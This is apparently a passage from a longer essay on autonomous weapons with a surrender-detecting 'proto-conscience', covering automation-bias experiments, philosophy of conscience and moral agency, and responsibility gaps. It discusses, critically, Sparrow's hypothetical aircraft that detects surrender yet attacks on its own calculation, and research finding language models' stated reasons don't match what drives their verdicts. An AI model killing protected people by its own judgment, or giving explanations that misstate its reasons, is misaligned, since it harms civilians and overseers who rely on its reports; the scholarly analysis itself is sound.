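In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and Clingo (2024) found severe automation bias. Participants had to tell enemies from civilians in a difficult visual task and decide whether to kill, and then a robot gave its opinion. According to *Study* (2024), UC Merced's account of the research, about two-thirds of them changed their minds when the robot disagreed. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random. Participants' accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

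Military training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

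Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This is weak evidence of aversion because, judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

Better evidence of aversion comes from an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a replica of a real targeting system. The experiment's abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who helped to run the experiment, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike based on information from an AI system than from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. More detailed information removed the difference.

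Distrust of the Israeli system made people more cautious because the system recommended strikes. A proto-conscience would warn against strikes, so the same distrust would lead people to dismiss its warnings. Kahn and colleagues describe such a case aboard the Vincennes, where the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian and the crew rejected that identification.

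In the experiment closest to a proto-conscience, labels like those of an AI system made no statistically significant difference to people's decisions, whether the labels were correct or incorrect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a stranger near friendly troops, some with labels and some without. The cadets could fire a simulated gun by clicking a mouse.

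The cadets had room to improve. A standard reading of the published estimates suggests that, in one set of clear clips, they decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29 percent when he carried a camera. They may have ignored the labels because Dobos and colleagues had told them the labels might be wrong. The study also had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect.

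People may rely on a machine mainly when they can't see well themselves. That would explain why Holbrook's participants followed random advice while the Australian cadets ignored correct labels. An operator looking at a blurred thermal image would be in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

### When the detector stays silent

People can also make errors of omission, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure these errors. Suppose 100 soldiers surrender in smoke. An operator working alone would miss 40 of them, and the detector would miss 50. If their errors are independent and the operator keeps looking, together they would miss only 20. If the operator waits for alarms instead, they would miss 50, which is 10 more than the operator would miss without a detector.

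War on the Rocks (2026) warns of a related problem, in which AI narrows the options before a commander realizes they have made a choice. If a system has already removed the possibility that a convoy is carrying wounded people, the commander never considers it, which is different from considering it and giving it too little weight.

Time pressure makes it harder to keep looking. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in pace by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. One reviewer working ten hours a day would have 12 minutes for each target. Press reports about Lavender described approvals in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early accounts of such haste were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

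### A machine with a conscience

Calling a detector a proto-conscience could encourage people to stop using their own consciences. Dobos and colleagues describe *moral buffering*, in which people let a machine share a decision so that they feel less guilt. Filler calls AI a "moral car wash" for leaders who want to experience violence as technically authorized instead of as their own act. Over time, relying on the detector could also cause *moral deskilling*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for losing moral judgment through lack of practice. An operator who has always let software look for raised hands may not notice them when the software fails.

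Nobody appears to have tested the effect of the word "conscience", but there is some evidence that descriptions and appearances matter. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the source of advice as thoroughly tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Holbrook and colleagues found modestly greater trust in more humanlike robots. A name that suggests moral understanding might have a similar effect, and it would be less informative than the system's test results.

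Warnings can also make people think more carefully by slowing a strike down. In the Israeli experiment, explanations led participants to evaluate the AI's advice more thoughtfully but also made them more willing to follow it. Filler wants militaries to build friction into their systems, mainly through testing, limits on use and authorization before a mission. A warning could add friction during the mission if it suspended the strike until someone answered. The analysts who reported possible children in Uruzgan could not suspend the strike, and it went ahead.

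It therefore matters what the weapon does when nobody answers. If the strike goes ahead, a busy operator can approve it by doing nothing. If the weapon holds fire, the warning blocks the strike until a human overrides it. Checking the warnings takes time, but perhaps not an unreasonable amount. At 30 seconds each, operators would spend almost five hours on the surrender detector's 590 alarms, or about three minutes for each surrendering soldier it found. A drone without a radio link couldn't reach an operator, so it would have to hold fire for all 590 alarms.

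## Does noticing amount to conscience or moral agency

Suppose an attack drone detects a man's raised hands and turns away. A soldier who did the same might say afterwards that his conscience had stopped him. Both responded to the same fact by holding fire, but whether "conscience" also describes what stopped the drone depends on what a conscience does and how much of that a detector can do.

### What people have meant by conscience

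The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* describes several overlapping uses of the word: knowledge of moral principles, assessment of one's own conduct against them, the motive to comply with them, and guilt at failing to comply. In every use, conscience concerns oneself. The Latin *conscientia* means knowledge shared with someone, traditionally oneself. A passer-by who sees a man kick a dog has noticed something wrong, but her conscience is involved when she asks whether she should have stopped him. Dent's *Conscience* (1998) similarly describes a faculty by which people learn moral truths and apply them to themselves.

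In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas distinguished moral principles from their application. He used *synderesis* to mean the mind's natural grasp of the first principles of conduct, about which he thought nobody errs. Conscience, in New Advent's translation of his *Summa Theologiae*, is "knowledge applied to an individual case", and is therefore something a person does. Aquinas described it as witnessing when people recognize what they have done, binding when they judge that they must or must not do something, and accusing or excusing when they judge an act afterwards.

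The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Aquinas's conscience as the conclusion of a *practical syllogism*, an argument that runs from a principle and a fact to what one should do. For the soldier, it might be:

1. I must not kill someone who has given up.
2. This man has given up.
3. Therefore, I must not kill him.

The principle in the first line rests on synderesis, and conscience draws the conclusion. The second line is a fact that the soldier has to see for himself, and a proto-conscience is an attempt to supply a machine with that fact.

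### How much of this the proposal covers

The harm ontology mostly contains knowledge about how people get hurt. A torturer could use the fact that hot oil burns skin as easily as a nurse could. Programmers can add a rule against attacking people who have surrendered, but storing a moral principle doesn't make the system a moral agent, since a printed manual can store the same principle.

The proposal comes closest to conscience where it applies knowledge to the machine's own acts. The care robot had to appear in its own graph because its weight and grip can injure people. A weapon's graph could likewise include its warhead and connect it to the man with his hands up. Unlike the output of software that only labels bystanders, the output would then concern what the weapon was about to do, as the soldier's conclusion does.

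A detector lacks the motive to comply. In a person, that motive has to come from within, whereas a detector affects nothing until engineers connect it to the decision to fire. Psychopaths often have normal moral beliefs, but they don't feel the remorse that other people feel when they act against such beliefs, so some psychologists say they lack a conscience. The simulated drone that classified bystanders well but still marked targets beside them had a similar gap between what it detected and what it did, though without malice or indifference.

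Guilt is missing too, although engineers have imitated some of its effects. Arkin's ethical adaptor adds up unexpected harm and switches off a robot's weapons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations after a mistake. Like guilt, both mechanisms help prevent repeated wrongs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Conscience*, the theologian Bonaventure saw guilt as a reaction to the frustration of a person's desire for good, and Arkin's running total of harm involves no such desire.

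Guilt can also be appropriate when there is no mistake to correct. Filler writes that decisions to harm carry a "moral remainder" even when they are justified. A commander who rightly orders a strike, knowing that it will probably kill a child, should still feel troubled afterwards. A mechanism that responds only to errors would not respond to such a decision.

People also appeal to conscience to protect their sense of who they are, as when a doctor refuses on principle to perform abortions. A weapon that withholds fire resembles a conscientious objector, but the resemblance ends once someone changes a setting so that it fires.

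Whether "proto-conscience" is an accurate term depends on what "proto" means. It is accurate if "proto" means something that comes before conscience, as seeing comes before judging. It is misleading if "proto" means an early stage that will grow into a conscience, because making a detector more accurate at moral-scene assessment doesn't give it motives. "Proto" could also mean a lesser version of conscience. Reichberg and Syse, in *Applying AI on the Battlefield*, a chapter in the same book as the proposal, explain that AI "mimics" human abilities in this sense, by having them in a diminished or analogous form. They apply this to sensation, memory and inference, where it is plausible, but it is less plausible for conscience because a detector has no motives or guilt, even in a weak form.

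Arkin's ethical governor covers more of the syllogism because it also contains the prohibition and draws the conclusion. Arkin's project therefore used a bolder name, "artificial conscience", although the governor still has no motive of its own.

### Moor's scale

The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four levels of ethical agent in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). The weapon examples below are additions to his scale.

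| Level | What puts a machine there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its use has moral consequences | A drone that people trained to find propane tanks |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in constraints that keep it safe | An autopilot, or a drone that holds fire at raised hands |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical principles and reasons with them | Arkin's governor, within its few rules |
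| Full ethical agent | It has the consciousness and free will that people are usually thought to have | An adult human, if any machine could join them |

A weapon whose proto-conscience isn't connected to the trigger stays at the lowest level of ethical agency. If the proto-conscience can veto firing, the weapon is an implicit ethical agent. The harm ontology goes a little further because it represents harms in a form that software can reason about, but the weapon would become an explicit ethical agent only if it also represented principles and reasoned from them to a decision.

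Moor thought explicit ethical agents were worth building while philosophers debated whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent. But a higher place in Moor's classification doesn't make a weapon safer. An autopilot that reliably keeps an aircraft level may be more trustworthy than a program that reasons carefully about whether someone is surrendering but has only a blurred image to work from.

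### Judging by what a machine does

A moral agent, as defined earlier, can act for moral reasons and can rightly receive praise or blame. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, 2004) proposes a less demanding definition. Under this definition, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. The paper separates moral agency from moral responsibility, which it doesn't attribute to such a machine.

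The answer depends on how closely an observer looks, which Floridi and Sanders call the *level of abstraction*. A drone that learns between flights may seem to a villager to change its own rules, while an engineer who can read the learning program sees that the drone follows the same rules throughout.

By this definition, a weapon doesn't need a proto-conscience to be a moral agent. A drone that learned to target propane tanks and never detected a human being could qualify, because it can cause great evil. The definition may help investigators trace harm to its sources, but it can't show that noticing people brings a weapon closer to moral agency.

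In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) set aside whether a machine can be genuinely moral and ask how to make it act "as if" it were. They disagree among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind, but they agree that engineers can work on its behavior without settling this. A toaster that starts a fire isn't blameworthy, and a complex machine that harms people without registering that it is doing so may not be either. But the machine still needs some way to register the harm it might cause, because people can be hurt whether or not it is to blame.

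Allen describes driving almost 2,000 miles from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, then trying to buy fuel with it. The card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious, and an employee removed the flag after listening to Allen's explanation. The computer had detected a real irregularity, but the employee could understand why it was harmless.

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen rate machines separately for autonomy and for sensitivity to moral considerations. The separation suits the proto-conscience, which is meant to increase a weapon's sensitivity without making it more autonomous. An attack drone with no radio link and no detector for people would have high autonomy and almost no sensitivity. Hellström, a computer scientist at Umeå University, also treats this as a matter of degree, but gives most weight to a robot's "autonomous power", especially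 its ability to learn, so a detector with a fixed list of features adds little by his measure.

Defenders of these functional views can point out that people judge each other by behavior too. An army, for example, judges a recruit's moral sense by what he does. But a recruit who lowers his rifle when a man surrenders in a snowy field will very probably do the same in a desert, because he has understood why surrender matters, while a network that learned to associate surrender with roads may not hold its fire there. Engineers can reasonably aim for a system that acts "as if" moral, provided they test it over a much wider range of situations than a human would need.

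### Practical wisdom and the will

Reichberg and Syse's objection bears most directly on the proposal because it is about noticing. Drawing on Aristotle and Aquinas, they argue that conditions in war change quickly and the enemy makes free choices, so no reasoning done beforehand can settle what to do at a given moment. A soldier has to pick out what matters as events unfold. Aristotle called the ability to do this well *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and Aquinas described a special form of it for war, "military prudence".

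According to Reichberg and Syse, noticing what matters morally takes will as well as intellect. The intellect supplies a general truth, such as that one should never intentionally harm noncombatants. The will is drawn to particular things, and supplies the thought "I do not want to harm this person". A person with a well-ordered will therefore attends to the features that matter morally. A machine has no will, they argue, so it can never have practical wisdom and can't be a trustworthy substitute for a soldier.

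The best reply accepts that people notice things this way but denies that it is the only way. Training can enable a network to detect wounds and raised hands without giving it any desires. Good will also doesn't guarantee that a person will notice what matters, since a kind soldier can miss a child in smoke. If practical wisdom includes well-ordered desire by definition, then a machine without desires lacks practical wisdom, but we can't infer from this how often the machine misses a surrender.

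The objection is stronger for features that nobody anticipated. Someone who doesn't want to hurt the people in a house will keep looking for signs of them, and may notice children's clothes on a washing line even if no instructor mentioned this sign. A detector with a fixed list of features would miss the clothes if they weren't on the list. Vision-language models have narrowed this difference because they can describe the washing line and what it suggests. Testing is needed to find out whether they do this reliably through a thermal camera and in a few seconds. Reichberg and Syse's argument gives a good reason to expect failures in unusual cases, but it doesn't show that no machine could notice well enough.

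### Agents that feel nothing

Carissa Véliz's *Moral Zombies* (2021) makes feeling a condition of moral agency. In philosophy, a *zombie* is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz argues that algorithms are moral zombies in how they function. To understand what it means to inflict pain, one must know from experience what pain is. A being that feels nothing can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons. An algorithm's values are at most items on a list with numbers attached, much like the costs *L* and *H* in the rule for holding fire.

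One objection is that people understand harms they have never suffered. Someone who has never been burned can know why it is wrong to burn others. Véliz can answer that this person has suffered in other ways and can draw on that to imagine being burned, while a machine that has never felt anything has no such experience to draw on.

Organizations pose a harder problem for Véliz. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that states and other formal organizations can be moral agents alongside individual people. Erskine's test is whether they can deliberate, understand their actions and the likely results, evaluate their reasons, and act on that reflection. A defense ministry can do this when it reviews a bombing and changes its rules, although it feels no pain. Erskine criticizes theorists who defend the agency of states by looking for something like human consciousness in them.

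Véliz could reply that a ministry gets its moral understanding from the people in it, who do feel. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open whether an organization could keep its agency if machines replaced its staff one by one. The dispute makes no difference to present weapons, though, because Erskine also denies that current AI systems are moral agents. They lack what Erskine calls "reflexive autonomy", roughly the ability to examine their own reasons and act on the result, so a system that detects raised hands can't evaluate whether raised hands ought to matter.

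### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument about reasons would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They imagine a racist who wants to kill members of an ethnic group. An army drawn mostly from that group invades his country, so he enlists. He attacks only lawful targets and never uses disproportionate force, but he kills every one of them out of hatred. Most people feel that something is wrong here, although he has broken no rule of war.

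Purves and his coauthors infer that a soldier's reasons matter as well as his conduct. They argue that a machine can't act for the right reasons because it can't act for reasons at all. On one common account, acting for a reason means acting from a belief and a desire. On another, it means treating some fact as counting in favor of the act. They think computers do neither, so an autonomous weapon is like a soldier who kills lawfully without caring about anyone.

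Critics can reply that the case bears on the soldier's character, which a machine doesn't have, but not on whether he may fire. If a bomber is about to destroy a town, a racist gunner may shoot it down, and it would be absurd to tell him to wait for a colleague with better motives.

Motives matter as evidence of what someone will do next. A racist who obeys the law while others are watching still should not be trusted alone with prisoners. A machine has no hatred, but it might have learned a rule that departs from the law only in rare cases. Its lawful record would then be just as misleading, which is a reason to test it in those cases.

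Another reply is that the commander supplies the reasons. An artillery shell has no motives, and nobody objects to it on that account, because the officer who ordered the shot had reasons for it. This reply works well for a weapon that an officer sends against one particular warship, but less well for a drone that searches a village, because the officer doesn't know who will die and so has no reason for killing that person in particular. The argument that autonomous weapons kill without reasons is therefore strongest where people leave most of the choice to the weapon.

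### Do emotions help soldiers notice?

Arkin and others argue that robots could fight more lawfully than people because they feel no fear, rage or hatred. A frightened soldier may shoot at a movement behind a door, while a robot can wait because it has no life to protect. It could also move closer to confirm its target, accept risks to shield civilians, and disable an enemy where a soldier would have to kill him.

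Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, two of the opponents whom Reichberg and Syse cite, hold that emotions support moral judgment and sometimes correct it. Mercy can lead a soldier to disobey a wrongful order or to help an enemy whose death would serve no purpose. An emotionless weapon would have no such check if hackers reprogrammed it to commit atrocities.

For examples of soldiers who showed mercy, Reichberg and Syse cite Adam Makos, who tells the story of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot. In December 1943 Stigler came up behind a badly damaged American bomber and saw wounded men through the holes in its side. The crew hadn't surrendered, so the law of war didn't protect them. Stigler held fire and escorted them toward the sea. A good detector could also have identified the wounded men. But a weapon programmed only to follow the law would have had no rule for sparing them unless somebody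 had added a more generous one.

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, a standard example in writing about conscience, shows a similar correction. Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery and then feels guilty, because he has grown up believing that this is theft. His sympathy rightly overrides his mistaken conscience. A system that applied an exact copy of Huck's principles would have sent Jim back.

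Both sides are right about some emotions. Rage makes soldiers worse at noticing who has surrendered, and sympathy probably makes them better at it. Arkin accepts part of this, since the ethical adaptor is modeled on guilt. Some machines can also now resist a wrongful order, since language models refuse most plainly unlawful requests. But whoever controls a model can usually train it not to refuse. Propaganda or brutal training can corrupt soldiers too, but a single software update could corrupt thousands of machines overnight.

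### Dignity and the label "person"

Johnson and Axinn also argue that killing by machine violates human dignity even when a human soldier could rightly have killed the same person. They compare a robot to "a high-tech mousetrap", which may be good enough for a mouse but not for a human being. Reichberg and Syse connect this to an essay by Thomas Nagel, who argued that even hostility in war is a relation between persons. A soldier attacks an enemy because of what the enemy is doing to him, and so still treats the enemy as a person, which a machine can't do.

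This argument may rule out too much. Roadside bombs and high-altitude bombing are just as impersonal, and few people object to them on grounds of dignity alone. Johnson and Axinn themselves permit defensive machines that kill anyone who enters an area after a clear warning. Reichberg and Syse point out that soldiers already know a battlefield is dangerous, so the same reasoning would permit a machine to attack them anywhere on it.

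A weapon with a proto-conscience would register that its target is a person, but that alone doesn't answer the objection, because labeling someone a person isn't the same as recognizing them as one. The philosopher Stephen Darwall uses the term *recognition respect* for giving proper weight, in deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. A drone built to hunt infantry also needs the label "person", but uses it to aim. A rescue drone could use the same network, with the same accuracy. Recognition therefore depends on how the label affects the decision and, in the full sense, also on why it has that effect.

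If the label can make the weapon hold fire, the respect this shows is best understood as its designers' respect, just as a speed bump outside a school shows a town's care for its children. This kind of respect has some value. Suppose that human soldiers fail to recognize 12 of 100 surrenders and a machine fails to recognize 5. Someone about to surrender would have good reason to prefer the machine, and anyone who objected to it on grounds of dignity would have to explain why human attention justifies seven more deaths. Where the numbers are close or unknown, as they are now, dignity is a stronger reason for leaving the decision with a person.

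### The papal position

Pope Leo XIV wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching), that "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation, for it involves conscience." The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops quotes this passage and calls lethal autonomous weapons a grave development. The bishops say the Holy See has consistently seen a problem in taking life-and-death decisions away from human moral agents.

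The claim about calculation resembles the premise that moral judgment isn't codifiable, and has the same difficulties. The claim about conscience is based instead on Catholic teaching, in which conscience bears witness to a law that God has placed in the human heart, so better engineering could not give a machine a conscience. This will persuade only people who share the belief, but others can reach the same practical conclusion from the arguments about reasons or dignity, or from doubts about whether the detectors work. The pope's sentence doesn't count against a detector that warns a person, since the person still makes the judgment.

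### Like a trained dog?

Hutler and colleagues place robots between tools and moral agents. They describe robots as semi-autonomous, meaning able to pursue goals in unfamiliar places without complete oversight, and take no position on whether this requires mental states. People train search dogs with methods suited to what dogs can do, rather than reasoning with them about the value of life. Hutler and colleagues want equally distinctive methods for robots, and probably distinctive moral rules.

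They doubted in 2023 that robots had a better sense of what is morally salient than a pet dog. Dogs have evolved alongside humans for thousands of years, and people have developed systematic ways of training them. A vision-language model now has one advantage over a dog, because it can explain why a pan handle endangers a child. The dog still has other advantages, since it can feel pain and fear and may want to please its handler.

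A dog therefore meets Véliz's condition, but nobody thinks it grasps the rule against attacking prisoners. A language model can state the rule and apply it to new cases, but there is no good evidence that it feels anything. Neither feeling nor skill with rules seems to be enough for moral agency. The comparison between dogs and autonomous weapons is most useful as advice about supervision. A handler stays near the dog, knows its habits and can call it back when its behavior looks wrong. Someone who launches a drone without a radio link gives up all of this.

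### Agency in language models

General-purpose language models have weakened some of the older arguments. In 2015, Purves and his coauthors could assume that computers have nothing like desires. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more consistent preferences. Some of these preferences were disturbing, such as valuing lives in some countries above those in others. Consistent preferences can partly explain a model's behavior, as desires would, though they don't prove that it has desires.

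Conscience also requires some self-knowledge. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about one time in five under the best settings. This is evidence of a limited and unreliable ability to report on its own states. The experiment did not directly test whether a model can assess its own conduct, and models have improved since.

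Other results are evidence against assuming that a model acts on the reasons it states. In the 2026 tests described earlier, morally irrelevant changes altered models' verdicts, and ratings often stayed the same after researchers removed the image that an explanation had seemed to rely on. Someone who gave a prisoner's wounds as the reason for sparing him, but would have said the same without seeing him, would not be acting for that reason.

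The AI models with the strongest claim to agency are too large to run on a small attack drone. A military could connect a large model to its weapons by radio, but a human could then usually make the decision over the same link.

Erskine warns of two mistakes about such systems. One is to assume that a machine must resemble a human to be a moral agent, which could lead people to overlook one that doesn't. The more immediate mistake is to believe that artificial moral agents already exist, and so to expect a weapon to show the restraint that its commanders should have exercised themselves.

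## Who is responsible when the machine decides

A weapon that isn't a moral agent can't be held responsible for the people it kills, so the blame for a wrongful death has to fall on a person or an organization. Some philosophers doubt that it always can, and use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where it seems that somebody should be blamed for a wrongful harm but nobody fairly can be.

### The argument for a gap

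Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper with that title. People normally blame a machine's maker or operator for the harm it does, because the maker or operator can predict and control its behavior. Matthias argued that this stops being fair when a machine keeps learning while in use, because neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do after months of experience. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

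Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly surrendering. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It detects the surrender but attacks anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A detector would therefore not have prevented the attack.

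Sparrow considers who might be responsible. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they told the army that the machine might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. A machine that learns will also make choices they could not predict, and blaming them for these would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander might be responsible for ordering the mission, as an officer is for ordering artillery fire that may miss. But the more the machine chooses for itself, the less responsible the commander is for its choices. Sparrow thinks nobody can hold the machine itself responsible, because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer. He compares the situation to the use of child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

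The argument can be set out like this:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon unless someone can be responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. Only a moral agent can be responsible for a death.
3. An autonomous weapon is not a moral agent.
4. For some of the wrongful deaths it causes, no human had the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to fight with autonomous weapons.

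Sparrow defends premise 1 by appealing to respect for the enemy. He argues that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, their deaths count for no more than those of vermin. Most of his critics reject either premise 1 or premise 4.

### Must someone be responsible for every death?

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that premise 1 fits the tradition in moral philosophy that judges a killing mainly by the killer's intentions better than the one that looks mainly at the target. The second tradition holds that killing someone who is responsible for an unjust threat can be permissible even if nobody could hold the killer responsible. This may justify some killings by machine. It does not justify the killings a proto-conscience is supposed to prevent, those of people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, because they no longer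 threaten anyone.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that some risk of wrongful death can be tolerable. Their reasoning resembles how people think about bridges. No bridge can withstand every flood, so a town chooses how severe a flood its bridge must survive. If a worse flood destroys it, engineers who met that standard are not to blame, and nobody concludes that building the bridge was wrong. Simpson and Müller judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly, and they think the public has a responsibility to regulate its design and manufacture.

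The comparison is less convincing in war. People who cross a bridge benefit from it and can vote out the council that chose the standard, but a wounded enemy doesn't benefit from the weapon and can't vote out the people who chose its standard. The argument could still justify the risk to him if a machine were less likely than a soldier to kill him wrongly, but no published figures appear to show this.

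In *AI responsibility gap* (2025), Huzeyfe Demirtas accepts that responsibility gaps exist, but argues that they are unproblematic and that AI raises no new kind of concern about responsibility. Older machines also cause deaths that are nobody's fault, for example when a well-maintained brake fails. But a carmaker whose brakes keep failing loses customers and lawsuits, while an army loses little when its drones kill wounded enemies. The army therefore has less reason than the carmaker to keep such deaths rare, unless someone can hold it responsible for them.

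### Did no human know enough?

Leveringhaus also objects that the argument too readily excuses the people who deploy a weapon. Although they can't know whom it will attack or when, they do know that it may behave in ways they haven't foreseen. They choose to impose that risk on everyone in the area, whether reasonably or recklessly.

For example, suppose that an army's drones fail to recognize 1 in 100 wounded fighters and attack those they fail to recognize. The army expects them to come across 500 wounded fighters during a campaign. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful killing is:

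1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993.

The expected number of deaths is five. A commander who knows these figures can't say who will die, but can be almost certain that someone will.

Often nobody knows the failure rate, especially if the software changes as it learns. Yet choosing to deploy a weapon with an unmeasured failure rate may itself be reckless. Armies can also prevent the problem Matthias described by freezing the software before a mission, so that they deploy the version that passed the tests. The UN group that negotiates on these weapons, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, took up a similar idea. Its *Rolling text* (2025) would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention.

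Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. Roughly, an officer controls an outcome if it depends reliably on what the officer does, even if someone or something else acts in between. An officer who orders a massacre controls whether the villagers die, although other people pull the triggers. Similarly, an officer who sends a drone to a trench of surrendering men controls whether they die if the drone would attack them in any similar conditions and they would have lived without the launch. The officer has less control if the attack depends on a fluke, such as a shadow that makes a crutch look like a rifle.

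Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) denies that the weapon decides anything, and argues that there would be no responsibility gap even if it did. On this view, the people who designed and programmed the weapon are responsible if its "decisions" merely carry out theirs. If it really does decide for itself, it is an agent and can be responsible.

A trained network that has learned to associate surrender with roads may attack men who surrender in fields. No engineer chose that rule, so it would be misleading to say that the engineers decided to attack those men. But they did choose the training images, and they decided when to stop checking what the network had learned. These choices may make them responsible, though for carelessness rather than for a decision to kill.

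### Answering for a death without being to blame

The word "responsible" covers several relationships. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, which people can extend to new technology. There may be good reason to demand an explanation but not to punish anyone. For example, the family of a man killed in a wrongful strike could demand that the army explain what happened, even if no one deserves prison.

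Someone might also volunteer to answer for a death. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener rejects this in *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), but thinks people can make themselves answerable simply by saying so, even after the harm. An officer who did this would have a duty to explain the death to those who ask, without pretending to be guilty of it.

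Kiener's proposal is more plausible, because agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy. If it did, an army could make a sergeant guilty of everything by paying him to accept the blame. But if officers can volunteer to answer for an autonomous weapon's decisions, they can also decline. An army could make answerability a condition of commanding such weapons, as ship captains answer for their ships, but the officer would then be accepting a duty of the job more than voluntarily filling a gap in responsibility.

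Other philosophers assign responsibility to groups. Isaac Taylor argues in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021) that a collective can be responsible where no individual is. Suppose a test engineer knows that a drone's detector fails above 50 meters, and a mission planner knows that the drone will fly at 200 meters. Neither knows what the other knows, so neither can foresee that the detector will fail. The defense ministry that employs them has both facts but no procedure for bringing them together, which is a fault in how the ministry works. Under Erskine's test for moral agency, discussed in the previous section, people could blame the ministry itself.

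When an organization takes the blame, individuals can hide behind it. A ministry can't go to prison, and taxpayers fund any compensation. Collective responsibility is therefore more useful alongside a search for careless individuals than as a replacement for it.

### Could anyone punish a machine?

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that criminal law could apply directly to AI systems. On this view, a system can meet the law's knowledge requirement by receiving and processing facts about its surroundings. Courts could adapt the penalties, substituting deletion for execution and a period out of service for prison.

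Hallevy's approach would make a proto-conscience incriminating. A drone that labeled a man "wounded" and then attacked him would count as having "known" that he was protected, while a drone without a detector would not. But this stretches the idea of knowledge very far, because the label could have been in a part of the software that had no connection to the trigger.

People punish for several reasons, and only some of them apply to machines. Switching off a drone stops it from doing more harm, as prison is supposed to do with people, and retraining it may improve its behavior, as rehabilitation is supposed to do. But engineers also shut down and repair faulty elevators without calling it punishment. Deterrence would work only on a system that could anticipate a penalty and change its behavior to avoid it. Retribution rests on the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, so it would apply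 only to a machine that could suffer.

Future machines might meet these conditions. But a machine that could suffer would also be a moral patient, and sending it to be destroyed would need the sort of justification that sending a soldier does. This would remove one of the main attractions of using machines. In the meantime, people still want to punish someone even when there is no suitable target. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher calls this a *retribution gap* and warns that people may look for a scapegoat.

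### What a record of noticing could prove

A proto-conscience might narrow the responsibility gap by leaving a record. Suppose a log shows that a drone estimated a 70 percent chance that a man was wounded, sent no warning and fired two seconds later. An investigator could rule out a failure to detect the wound and look for whoever decided what the weapon should do with the detector's output. Without the log, the army could say that nobody can find out why the drone fired.

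Such records have limits. If a drone fails to detect a man's wound, its log looks the same as if he had been unhurt, so investigators would need the video as well as the labels. An attack drone destroys its memory along with itself, so the data survives only if the drone transmits it first, which requires a radio link. The army would hold any surviving records and might have little interest in releasing them.

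Records can create a perverse incentive too. If a wound flagged by a drone can be used as evidence against a commander, the commander may prefer a drone that flags nothing. The duty in Protocol I to do "everything feasible" to verify targets should count against that choice. Once a reliable detector is available at a reasonable price, leaving it out is a failure to take a feasible precaution.

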